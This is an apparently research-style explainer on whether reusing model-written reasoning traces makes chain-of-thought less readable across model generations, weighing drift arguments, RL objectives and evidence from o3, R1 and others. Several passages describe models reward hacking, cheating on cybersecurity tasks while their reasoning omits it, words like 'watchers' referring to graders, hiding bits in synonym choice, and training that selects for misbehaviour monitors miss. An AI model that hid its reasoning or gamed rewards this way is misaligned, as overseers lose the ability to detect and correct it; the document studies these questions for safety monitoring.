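# Does training on model-generated data make chain-of-thought reasoning less readable from one model generation to the next?

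## How reasoning text is trained and passed from one model to the next

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. A trace may be three lines of arithmetic or as long as a book, and it mostly reads like a person thinking aloud in English. Safety teams at AI companies check these traces, usually with a second model doing most of the reading, for signs that a model is cheating on its task or planning something its users would object to.

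The practice works only while the text stays readable. Developers reward models for correct answers and mostly don't reward or penalize the wording of the reasoning. They also train new models on reasoning written by older ones. If odd wording appears in one model's reasoning and its successor copies it, the oddness could accumulate until people can no longer follow the text. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, and their disagreement depends on details of how a model learns to write its reasoning.

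### Why a model writes its reasoning down

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running a calculation through a fixed number of layers in order, so a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow can't finish in one pass. But the model reads everything it has written before choosing the next token, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write 3,760 (47 × 80) and 282 (47 × 6), then add them. The text serves as working memory, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through it.

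This explains why the text carries information, but not why the information should be in English. A model could in principle use the word "table" to store a carried digit. It tends to use words in their ordinary sense because it was first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Later stages of training affect this tendency in different ways.

### What each stage copies and what it rewards

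Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the true token more likely. The model learns to reproduce whatever text it is trained on, and there is no reward. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes an unusually clean case. The model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, with no model-written text added on purpose, and Microsoft AI tried to remove any that had come in from the web.

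Midtraining comes next and uses a smaller, more selective data mixture with a lot of mathematics and code. Developers differ on whether to include reasoning traces at this stage. Microsoft AI left them out, so its model had not been trained on any when reinforcement learning began. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family published with all its training data. Its 100-billion-token midtraining mixture, meant to prepare the model for the later stages, deliberately included traces.

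Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training* goes further and changes the documents themselves, using an annotator model to insert thoughts between the sentences of ordinary text. A new model then trains on half of the result by next-token prediction. It learns to predict the inserted thoughts as well as the original sentences, so it picks up the annotator's phrasing along with the document's. On the other half, the new model receives the opening of a passage, writes a thought of its own and predicts how the passage continues. A judge model compares the prediction with the real continuation and awards 1 or 0, but does not score the thought. Developers have good reason to like the method, because a small Llama model trained this way before ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 38% on a set of hard mathematics and science benchmarks, against 12% for one that went straight to reinforcement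 learning.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but on much narrower data, made up of worked examples that each contain a question, a trace and an answer. Every token of the trace counts towards the loss, including any verbal tics. Human-written traces are expensive, so developers usually take them from another model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million synthetic traces from two models by other companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The next stage in that pipeline is preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

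Outcome-based reinforcement learning comes last, and in it the model copies no outside text at all. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity that this training pushes up as

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

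where x is the problem, y the correct answer and z a trace. The trace appears only inside the sum. Two traces that lead to the right answer equally often are worth the same, however they read.

The usual algorithm is also blunt about where it assigns credit. In the version that Microsoft AI adapted, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model produces a group of attempts at one problem, and attempt i gets the score

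A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the attempt receives that same score. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful one scores about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If the successful attempt contains an invented abbreviation, training reinforces the abbreviation as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many problems, an abbreviation that has no effect should appear in failures as often as in successes, so its positive and negative scores should roughly cancel. An abbreviation that helps, or that tends to appear alongside something that helps, will become more common.

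Few developers use outcome-based reinforcement learning in its pure form. Microsoft AI saw foreign words appear in the reasoning as it let the traces grow longer, and linked them to instability in the training run. It therefore added two terms to the reward. The first is a bonus for staying in English, which shrinks by 0.0025 for each non-English word in the trace, up to a total of 0.5. The second is a length penalty that is stronger on easy problems than on hard ones. Technically, this training scored the reasoning text directly, which outcome-based reinforcement learning by definition does not do. However, the penalty on non-English words does not apply to English words that have changed their meaning.

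### The loop between generations

Model-written reasoning becomes training data when developers use the outputs of reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning. An early example of this loop is *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022). A model writes rationales for many problems, and the researchers keep those that reach the right answer. Where the model fails, they show it the right answer and have it write a rationale to fit. They fine-tune on both sets and repeat. Some of the reasoning that the model learns to imitate was therefore written to fit an answer it had already been given.

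Microsoft AI gives the fullest description of the loop in a large model. It collects traces that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, keeps those that ended in correct answers, and fine-tunes a clean midtrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) on roughly a million of them. Reinforcement learning then resumes from there. The company first did this partly because small numerical mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it would build up until a run collapsed, and restarting on fresh weights cleared them. It also uses the method whenever a better pretrained or midtrained model becomes available, to carry progress forward to what it calls "the next generation of models". The same method lets it combine three specialist models, one for science, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, by fine-tuning a single model on traces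 from all three before a last round of reinforcement learning.

Zheng, a co-author of the theorem-proving system BFS-Prover-V2, calls such a restart a soft reset and reports the same pattern there: performance dips slightly, then rises above its previous peak. Before each reset, the strongest model solves the entire set of problems again, and its shorter, cleaner solutions replace all the older ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 went through a similar restart, training from its base model on about 600,000 generated reasoning examples.

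A reset discards the old model's weights and trains a new model on its reasoning traces. The new model can learn from the old one only through that text, so the choice of traces matters a good deal. In Microsoft AI's experiments, traces that ended in wrong answers taught the new model about as well as those that ended in correct ones, and the company dropped them only because it had enough correct traces without them. The experiments also found that choosing the shortest traces did worse than choosing at random. Traces from late in the run worked better than early ones, so the next model copies text produced after the most reinforcement learning. A filter that checks only the final answer will pass both readable and garbled traces if the answer is correct.

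There is less evidence about companies that publish less. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed an OpenAI post on training errors after discussions with the company's staff. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, it stated that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on outputs from previous ones, and conjectured that later models may inherit unmonitorable reasoning this way. OpenAI has since nearly confirmed the fine-tuning practice. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward for playful style, and describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs go back into fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the word "goblin". However, the metaphors were in answers, so this doesn't establish whether reasoning text behaves the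 same way.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, which covers how developers refine models after pretraining, says that models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier. It defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model wholly or partly generated.

### Drift within a run and drift across generations

Language drift is the gradual shift of a model's wording, word meanings or grammar away from ordinary human language. Sullivan and Koller define it as the average distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the distributions of human and model responses to a given prompt. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the human distribution, so the definition is more useful for proofs than for measurement. It also covers the trace and the answer together, so a model that simply gets more answers right than people do will count as having drifted.

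Drift can happen on two time scales. Within one training run, reinforcement learning may shift the wording step by step, as with Microsoft AI's foreign words. Across generations, what matters is how much of that shift survives the reset. A crude sum shows why the two need separate treatment. Let each reinforcement learning run add an amount r of drift, and let a share k of the old model's drift pass to its successor through the copied traces. If d is the drift at the end of a generation, then

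d (next generation) = k · d (this generation) + r.

If k = 0, every generation ends with drift r, so drift doesn't build up across generations, however large r is. If k = ½, drift levels off at 2r. If k = 1, it grows by r each generation without limit. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real drift is not a single number and r is unlikely to stay constant. Still, evidence that reinforcement learning distorts language is evidence about r, the drift each training run adds, and doesn't establish k, the share of earlier drift that the next model inherits. Much of the argument over successive generations is about k, which depends on how developers select and clean the traces they reuse.

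Microsoft AI published some excerpts from late in its model's training, after repeated resets. They are clipped in places but readable, with recognisable mathematics and remarks such as "Wait, let's re-examine". The company chose them to illustrate better problem-solving, so they are weak evidence about the typical trace. The language bonus was also active throughout training.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

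A readable trace can leave out the real reason for a model's answer. In an invented example, a model has to choose between two suppliers, and the prompt mentions in passing that the manager likes Supplier A. The model writes: "A costs more per unit but delivers in two days. A late part would stop the line, so speed matters most. I choose A." This reasoning is easy to follow. But if we delete the remark about the manager and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, the model chooses B, which shows that the remark decided the choice even though the trace never mentions it.

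That trace has legibility, which is how well a reader can follow it, but lacks faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4. Reasoning that is confused or has no bearing on the output can still get full marks if a person can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A trace in the wrong language can score 0 for legibility and still get full marks for coverage. They do not score faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to check a trace against it.

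Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. It depends on the trace, the monitor and the property. For example, a monitor can use the supplier trace to tell which supplier will get the order, but not to detect favouritism. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) score monitorability by planting a hint in the prompt, measuring how much it raises the success rate, and counting how often the monitor notices that the model relied on it. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least half of the successes, so a good monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 30% of them, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

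### What the monitor gets to see

A monitor is usually another language model instructed to look for one thing, and developers choose how much information to give it. A reasoning-only monitor receives the prompt and the reasoning trace. An action-only monitor receives the prompt and what the monitored model did, such as the code it submitted or the answer it gave. An all-messages monitor receives both the reasoning and the actions. The difference in accuracy between an all-messages monitor and an action-only one is a fair measure of how much the trace helps.

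While training what was then its most capable model, OpenAI used the older GPT-4o to monitor it for reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The company's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitor with access to the model's reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one with access to only its actions and outputs.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, analyze how a monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace can fail. The trace must carry information about the output for the monitor to help, but that isn't enough, because a trace might reveal what a program will call its variables without revealing whether the program cheats. Even when the relevant information is there, the monitor can misjudge what the trace will lead the model to do, which they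 call the information gap, or whether the resulting output is bad, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, but language drift would widen the information gap. A copy of the model would have no information gap, since it interprets the text exactly as the writer does, but a safety team that used the copy as its monitor would be trusting the model it set out to check.

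## The view that reasoning drifts from ordinary language unless something holds it there

Some researchers expect reasoning to drift away from ordinary English by default. They argue that models write like people because of pretraining, and that outcome-based reinforcement learning does nothing to preserve this style. More reinforcement learning therefore gives the wording more opportunity to drift.

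Bronson Schoen holds a fairly strong form of this view. He works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might covertly pursue goals of their own, and he has read an unusual amount of raw reasoning through its work with OpenAI. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he guesses that models have a lot of slack in their reasoning, come up with shorthand, and face no pressure to return to standard English. He compares the result to notes on a phone and doesn't think it is an efficient language. In a 2025 study, Arun Jose also claims that models do worse when their illegible passages are removed.

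The July 2025 joint paper on monitorability, by Korbak and colleagues, is more cautious than Schoen, who thinks he is already reading reasoning that has drifted. Its 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They write that before reasoning models, nearly all the pressure in training came from text that people had written or judged, and that outcome-based reinforcement learning breaks this link. It treats a reasoning trace much like activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, which nobody expects to be in English. Neither is supervised directly, and both change in whatever way leads to better-scoring answers. But the paper says only that reasoning "might" become less legible as this training grows, and it describes a strong "natural language prior" from pretraining as a counterweight.

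Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares reasoning traces with human languages. The Old English word *gesælig*, roughly "blessed", took about a thousand years to become "silly". The change was slow because parents and children had to understand each other at every step. Andresen argues that a reasoning trace has no listener who has to understand it. This isn't quite right, since the model reads its own trace and learned to read from human text. However, training can at once change how the model reads a word and how the model uses that word. Something similar happened in earlier experiments with pairs of agents.

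### Agents that stopped writing normal English

In one of these experiments, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) started with simple networks that knew no language. According to Sullivan and Koller, the researchers rewarded the agents for reaching goals and let them exchange abstract symbols, and the agents invented a code whose symbols combined into larger messages. A reward for success was therefore enough to create something like a language, but the experiment did not test whether agents would drift from a language they already knew.

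Lewis and colleagues (2017), at Facebook, trained agents on human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then used reinforcement learning to get them better deals. When the researchers updated both agents, the dialogue diverged from human language, so they kept one fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) had language models play referential games, in which a speaker describes an item and a listener has to pick it out. The language drifted there too, and some words changed their meanings. The game allows this because the speaker can say "dog" for pictures of cats and both players still get full marks, as long as the listener learns to pick cats when it receives "dog".

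Lu and colleagues (2020) reduced this drift by repeatedly training a student model to imitate text from an agent that had just been trained with reinforcement learning, then continuing that reinforcement learning from the student. This resembles what developers now do between generations, so earlier research doesn't all suggest that training on model-generated text makes reasoning less readable.

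These experiments used models that were much smaller than modern language models and knew English much less well. They show that rewarding success can shift words from their usual meanings, but they are a poor guide to how fast this would happen in a model pretrained on trillions of words.

### What the reward leaves free

A little algebra makes the argument exact. For a problem x, a model π writes a trace z and then an answer y. Let the reward R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common training objective is

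J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The term E[R(y)] is the average reward over the model's own attempts, which here is its success rate. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(z, y | x) / π_ref(z, y | x)) over the traces and answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model writes things the reference model would rarely write. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes β as setting how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model.

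To find the best possible model for one problem, we can treat the probability of each trace-and-answer pair as a separate variable and require that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. A multiplier λ enforces the requirement, and setting the derivative for each pair to zero gives

R(y) − β · [log(π(z, y | x) / π_ref(z, y | x)) + 1] + λ = 0.

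Solving for π gives

π*(z, y | x) = π_ref(z, y | x) · exp(R(y)/β) / C,

where C is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each pair keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on whether the answer was right. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

We want to know about the traces, so we add up over the answers that each trace might lead to:

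π*(z | x) = π_ref(z | x) · W(z) / C, with W(z) = 1 + p(z) · (exp(1/β) − 1).

Here p(z) is the chance that the reference model answers correctly after writing trace z. The wording of z appears nowhere in the weight W(z) except through that chance. For two traces,

π*(z₁ | x) / π*(z₂ | x) = [π_ref(z₁ | x) / π_ref(z₂ | x)] · [W(z₁) / W(z₂)].

If both traces succeed equally often, the last factor is 1 and training doesn't change their relative odds. Suppose the reference model writes a plain trace twice as often as a clipped one. If each leads to the right answer 70% of the time, the plain trace is still twice as common after training. If the plain trace succeeds 60% of the time and the clipped one 90%, and β is 0.1, the plain trace is only about 1.33 times as common after training.

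So under this objective, wording changes systematically only when it goes along with reward, whether or not it causes the reward.

The formula also implies that, at the optimum, no trace can become more than 1/P times as likely as it was, where P is the reference model's overall success rate on the problem. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, a strange phrasing can at most double in frequency. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the phrasing could become up to a thousand times as common. This fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift will occur mostly on tasks that the starting model can't already do. But this limit is calculated for a single problem, and real training uses one set of weights for all its problems, so a habit from one can spread to others.

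The KL term also penalizes distance from the reference model, not from human language. If a developer fine-tunes a new model on its predecessor's traces and then uses that model as the reference, the reference includes any drift the model picked up from those traces. The penalty would then discourage a return to plainer English as well as further drift.

### Without the KL term

When β is zero, the objective contains only the success rate, so any model that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it reasons in plain English or in long rows of dots. Because no single distribution over traces is best, the result of training depends on the starting model and on what happens during training.

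Sullivan and Koller prove a version of this view. They represent outcome-based reinforcement learning as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and show that drift across such sequences has no upper limit. Drift does have a limit in their treatment of supervised fine-tuning, where each model must fit the training data at least as well as the one before it.

The proof about reinforcement learning covers every sequence that satisfies the definition, including many that no real algorithm would follow, so it shows that the definition allows drift but not how likely drift is. The limit for fine-tuning depends on the dataset. If the data are a drifted model's traces, a model that fits them well will reproduce the drift. Fine-tuning keeps a model close to whatever it copies, so k in the crude sum for successive generations can still be large.

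Their third theorem states that for any cap on language drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable without giving up performance. The proof alone doesn't support that conclusion, because their measure of drift also counts answers, so a model can drift without changing its reasoning. They reply that if a trace people would write for a wrong answer now leads to a right one, its meaning must have changed. But a model could also write a new and correct argument in ordinary English. This would count as drift because few people would have produced it, but a person could still follow it. They also don't establish how much reward a model would lose under a given cap in practice.

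### Four ways the wording could change

People who expect drift often have different processes in mind, and these predict different things.

The simplest pressure is toward compression. Developers pay for every token, and many penalize long traces. Suppose the reward falls by c for each token in the trace. If two traces succeed equally often but one is ΔL tokens shorter, the shorter one's odds against the other rise by a factor of exp(c · ΔL / β). With c = 0.0005, β = 0.1 and a saving of 200 tokens, that is about 2.7. We should expect dropped articles, abbreviations and missing steps in every run, because the pressure always favors shorter traces. Developers can penalize length only so much. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties often cause a collapse in which traces suddenly shorten and accuracy falls with them.

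Compression can't be the whole explanation. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that models often copy out the entire question in their reasoning, and the interviewer pointed out that a severe length penalty should remove this first. Jargon also isn't always shorter than plain language. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge".

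Neutral drift is random change that needs no advantage to spread. In a small population of animals, a gene that doesn't affect survival can become universal or vanish by luck. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds an equivalent effect in Group Relative Policy Optimization, because each update relies on a limited group of attempts. The typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group halves it. These fluctuations can accumulate unless a KL term pulls the model back towards the reference model, so separate runs without one should drift in different directions.

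There is a further twist. Equally good options don't stay level under this kind of training, because the commoner one gets larger updates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate for an idealized learner choosing among outcomes:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where p is an option's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Say a model picks correct option A 60% of the time, correct option B 20% and a wrong option 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A's term is 0.12 and B's is 0.04, so A pulls ahead although B is just as good. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small test with three correct tokens, where training settled on some of them at the expense of the rest. The more uneven the starting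 probabilities, the faster this happened.

Neither result is about the wording of traces. If they carry over to wording, they are as much evidence against the drift view as for it, because the most common wording at the start of training is usually ordinary English. Amplifying that wording would be more likely to make reasoning repetitive than strange. The process is more worrying across generations, because a model that has copied odd phrases from its predecessor may start training with those phrases as the more common option, and training would then amplify them.

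The KL term may also restrain the model less in practice than the formula suggests. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) finds that its effect is usually much smaller than the reward's unless β is large. The term mainly raises probabilities that have fallen too low, which would help keep ordinary phrases from disappearing but do less to suppress new ones.

Leftover habits can begin by accident, because training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including its verbal tics. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this biases models towards learning whole templates. The effect is largest on hard problems. If one attempt out of sixteen succeeds, its score relative to the group is about +3.87. Over enough problems, the rewards and penalties for a useless tic should cancel out, but the model may get better at the task before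 that happens. Once every attempt succeeds, all the scores are zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the update, leaving only the KL term if the developer uses one. A useless habit can therefore persist because training has stopped working on the problems that produced it. If this explains a strange phrase, deleting the phrase should not make the model's answers worse.

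Words can also acquire private meanings, which is the hardest change for a monitor to notice because the words themselves are ordinary. Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe a possible case in an OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). They examined checkpoints from part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before its safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but later became more common and more often referred to something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as whoever might be grading the model. Finding these words took extensive manual review, whereas o3's better-known repeated words are easy to spot.

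This is good evidence that the word's usage changed during reinforcement learning, but it only suggests that the meaning changed too. Over the same period, o3 reasoned more about graders and oversight in general, which could have changed how it used the word without giving the word a new meaning. A better test would hold the topic fixed and check whether an outside reader misunderstands the word.

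These processes can contribute to one another. Schoen guesses in the interview that certain words first become frequent for no good reason, and that models then sometimes come to use them meaningfully. He informally estimates that the words make sense about a third of the time. If he is right, a word that starts as a leftover habit can acquire a private meaning, and an experiment that deletes strange words will give different results depending on how far this has gone.

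### Is readable reasoning a warning sign?

Schoen therefore worries more about clean reasoning than messy reasoning. If outcome-based training doesn't constrain wording, then tidy, polite English at the end of a long training run suggests that some other pressure shaped the text. A model under that pressure may also have learned to leave out what a monitor most needs, such as a plain statement that it is about to cheat. He grants that the correlation isn't perfect.

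Korbak and colleagues list several ways that training can put pressure on the reasoning without developers intending it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can also affect the reasoning. If people see the reasoning while they rate answers, a reward model may learn their preferences about it. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix reward hacking, then over many runs they may select for models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Fine-tuning on earlier models' traces would add another route, since a new model could inherit the effects of pressure that its developer never applied to it directly.

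As evidence, Schoen cites UK AI Security Institute tests of how often models cheat on cybersecurity tasks and how often their reasoning mentions the cheating. He reports that Anthropic's Fable, whose reasoning is readable, was the least likely to mention it. This supports his worry that readable text can omit important things, but it doesn't establish the separate claim that training pressure made the text readable.

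One objection to the drift view is that no trace can count against it if a garbled trace is taken as a sign of drift and a readable one as a sign of hidden pressure. Developers rarely publish everything they did to the text, so proponents can nearly always attribute a readable trace to hidden pressure.

I think the objection is right about one use of the argument and too strong about another.

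## The view that strange reasoning text is an accident of particular training runs

Some writers think readable reasoning needs no special explanation. If they are right, a readable trace is not evidence of hidden pressure. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, sets out six possible causes of odd reasoning text and argues that people have focused too much on the idea that models are inventing a better language. Another writer, nostalgebraist, thinks readability depends on the messy details of each training run. Both accept that OpenAI's o3 writes very strange text, but they blame the worst of it on poorly constrained training. Neither predicts that every model will write tidy English, and nostalgebraist says there is little direct evidence about what makes traces readable.

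### Why ordinary language should be the cheap option

A pretrained model can already reason in English. A private code would have to develop during reinforcement learning, which gives only one score for a whole attempt. 1a3orn compares this with how people work. Mathematicians add new notation, such as that of calculus, to a language they already speak. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has not featured in important discoveries.

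The comparison is limited because people have to understand each other and take years to learn a new language. Training, however, continually adjusts how a model uses words, so a word could gradually take on a new meaning without any step that looks like inventing a language.

A better argument is that English can already express fine distinctions. One reader of the typology pointed out that a model can call a plan "firm", "robust", "sound" or any of five other words, and that a free choice among the eight could carry three hidden bits of information (2³ = 8). 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning, so it is unclear why a model would build a code that ignores those differences. Hiding reasoning in ordinary text is also hard for models, even when researchers try to teach them to do it.

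Wasteful text also costs money, so 1a3orn expects company budgets and well-designed reinforcement learning to reduce it. The length penalty that favors clipped notes discourages padding too. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a string of its own favorite odd words, the model wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. A length penalty would apply to all of that repetition, which is at least 196 tokens long.

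Meta's experience with its coding model CWM supports only part of this. In a passage that Schoen quoted in reply to 1a3orn, Meta reports that gibberish usually lowered rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could increase again, because training reinforced some successful attempts that contained gibberish. Length penalties may also be weakest on hard problems, where they matter most. Microsoft AI's penalty, for example, is lighter on those problems.

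The argument about token use also doesn't apply to a word that changes its meaning, since "watchers" takes the same number of tokens whatever it refers to. 1a3orn treats such neutral drift as a separate possibility and doubts it because of how pretraining and midtraining work, but has only outlined the argument.

### Shorthand that people already use

1a3orn also gave DeepSeek V3.2 logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its traces went on, the model dropped forms of "to be", left out spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. DeepSeek trains this model with a length penalty, so the shortened text looks like an efficient new code.

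But the abbreviations save almost no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, while 1a3orn's version with the words written out took 89. The model seems to have copied human note-taking, including habits that save keystrokes but not tokens.

A spelling mistake in one trace supports the same conclusion. The trace contained the Chinese phrase 也不知到, which should end in 道. Both characters sound like "dào", so people who type Chinese by sound easily confuse them. A model doesn't type by sound, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

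These examples are good evidence against a new language built for efficiency, but weaker evidence that reasoning will stay readable, because one person's shorthand can be very hard for another to follow. Schoen's own comparison was with notes on a phone, so the two sides mostly agree about clipped sentences but disagree about whether ordinary words will also change meaning.

### Where reinforcement learning starts

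Both writers think a model's style at the start of reinforcement learning matters a lot, and 1a3orn thinks midtraining largely sets it. On this argument, reasoning that starts out readable can stay that way through a long run, but reasoning that doesn't may be unreadable even after a short one.

The formula for the KL objective partly supports them, because two equally successful traces keep their original relative odds. Sullivan and Koller also cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who propose that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

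An experiment by Sullivan and Koller suggests that this protection works when a model has relatively little to learn. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on worked solutions. To test how easy the traces were to follow, they had other models guess each answer from part of the trace. Qwen answered about 61% of problems correctly before training, and about two thirds of its gain from reinforcement learning came from learning to stop after answering. Its traces were as easy to follow after reinforcement learning as after fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma began at about 8% and 3%, so they had much more to learn, and reinforcement learning left their traces harder to follow than fine-tuning did.

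This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from just three models, which differ in many other ways. If the pattern holds, a good starting point protects readability more on tasks a model can nearly do already than on new kinds of problems, which are the ones developers most want to train on. The strict form of the argument is also hard to reconcile with o3, whose use of "watchers" changed between checkpoints of the same run.

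### Six explanations for strange text

If a model is developing a better language, its odd words serve a function. 1a3orn suggests that o3's use of "watchers" could be an early step toward such a language, in which more words would later take on special senses. A working new language should probably follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as human languages do. Under this law, the frequency of the nth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/(n + b)^a, where a and b are constants.

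The odd words could instead be spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products with no function. These are the leftover habits described earlier, which 1a3orn compares to an athlete's habit of wearing red socks after winning in them. In one example, o3 repeats "illusions" and "overshadows" many times, apparently to no purpose.

The text in a context refresh has no meaning either, but it helps a model that is stuck in one line of reasoning. The model fills some space with other text so that the old ideas have less influence on what comes next. In one trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, and then returns to the task. 1a3orn expects such text to come in large blocks, and to be less common in models with tools because using a tool also breaks up repetitive reasoning.

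Word frequencies in o3's reasoning are evidence against deliberate obfuscation, the idea that a model garbles its text so that people can't read it. When o3 works on science puzzles, "marinade" appears in its reasoning 8,344 times as often as in normal human text. The figure is lower, at 6,943 times, in alignment tests, where the model would have more reason to hide something.

1a3orn compares natural drift, the neutral change described earlier, to changes in the speech of islanders cut off for four centuries. If drift alone explained the strange text, penalizing non-human language would not reduce performance. DeepSeek found that its language reward slightly reduced R1's performance, so drift is probably not the only cause.

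The last explanation, conflicting shards, is that two learned routines interfere with each other. A question that combines two unrelated subjects might trigger both routines at once and produce jumbled text, much as a distracted person can put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

| Explanation | If someone deletes the odd text | If training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | Accuracy falls a lot | Special meanings spread to more words |
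| Spandrels | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all | Repetition lingers, but shrinks if length is costly |
| Context refresh | Accuracy falls somewhat | Blocks of filler grow more common on long problems |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Accuracy falls if the text contains real reasoning | Garbling increases if training punishes what monitors find |
| Natural drift | Accuracy falls about as much as it would for plain words | Separate runs move in different directions |
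| Conflicting shards | Little effect, or an improvement | Jumbles fade as the model practices |

1a3orn gives the deletion predictions for a better language, spandrels and context refresh, and expects no large increase from conflicting shards. The other entries follow from the mechanisms. The deletion test is hard to interpret because, as Arun Jose noted in reply to 1a3orn, a model may do worse simply from losing text it is used to. One cause can also turn into another. For example, a repetition that began as a spandrel might later help as a context refresh.

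The typology also covers explanations other than accident. If strange text is a better language for reasoning, or the result of steady natural drift, that would support the view that reasoning becomes strange by default. Spandrels and conflicting shards fit the accident view best, because developers could remove them without losing anything useful.

### Do readable models elsewhere count as evidence?

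If long reinforcement learning made reasoning strange by default, we would expect many models' reasoning to resemble o3's. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, among others, and found none as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, or probably had much more reinforcement learning. 1a3orn looked through hundreds of traces from open models and found no unreadable ones that seemed to arise naturally.

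Jose (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote unreadable text, and across 14 models, the larger ones tended to be less readable than smaller ones trained in the same way. This trend would be hard to explain if unreadable reasoning were just an accident of particular training runs.

However, the R1 result seems to have come from a faulty server. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated the test with another hosting company, using the same 100 graduate-level science questions and the same GPT-4o judge. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. Because accuracy improved too, the more readable version was probably the one running correctly. Jose agreed that this undermined some of the paper's claims, but thought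 that other evidence still supported Schoen's claims.

The correction may also affect the trend with model size. Jose had scored smaller models trained on R1's outputs at about 3.3. If those scores are right, the corrected R1 is more readable than the smaller models.

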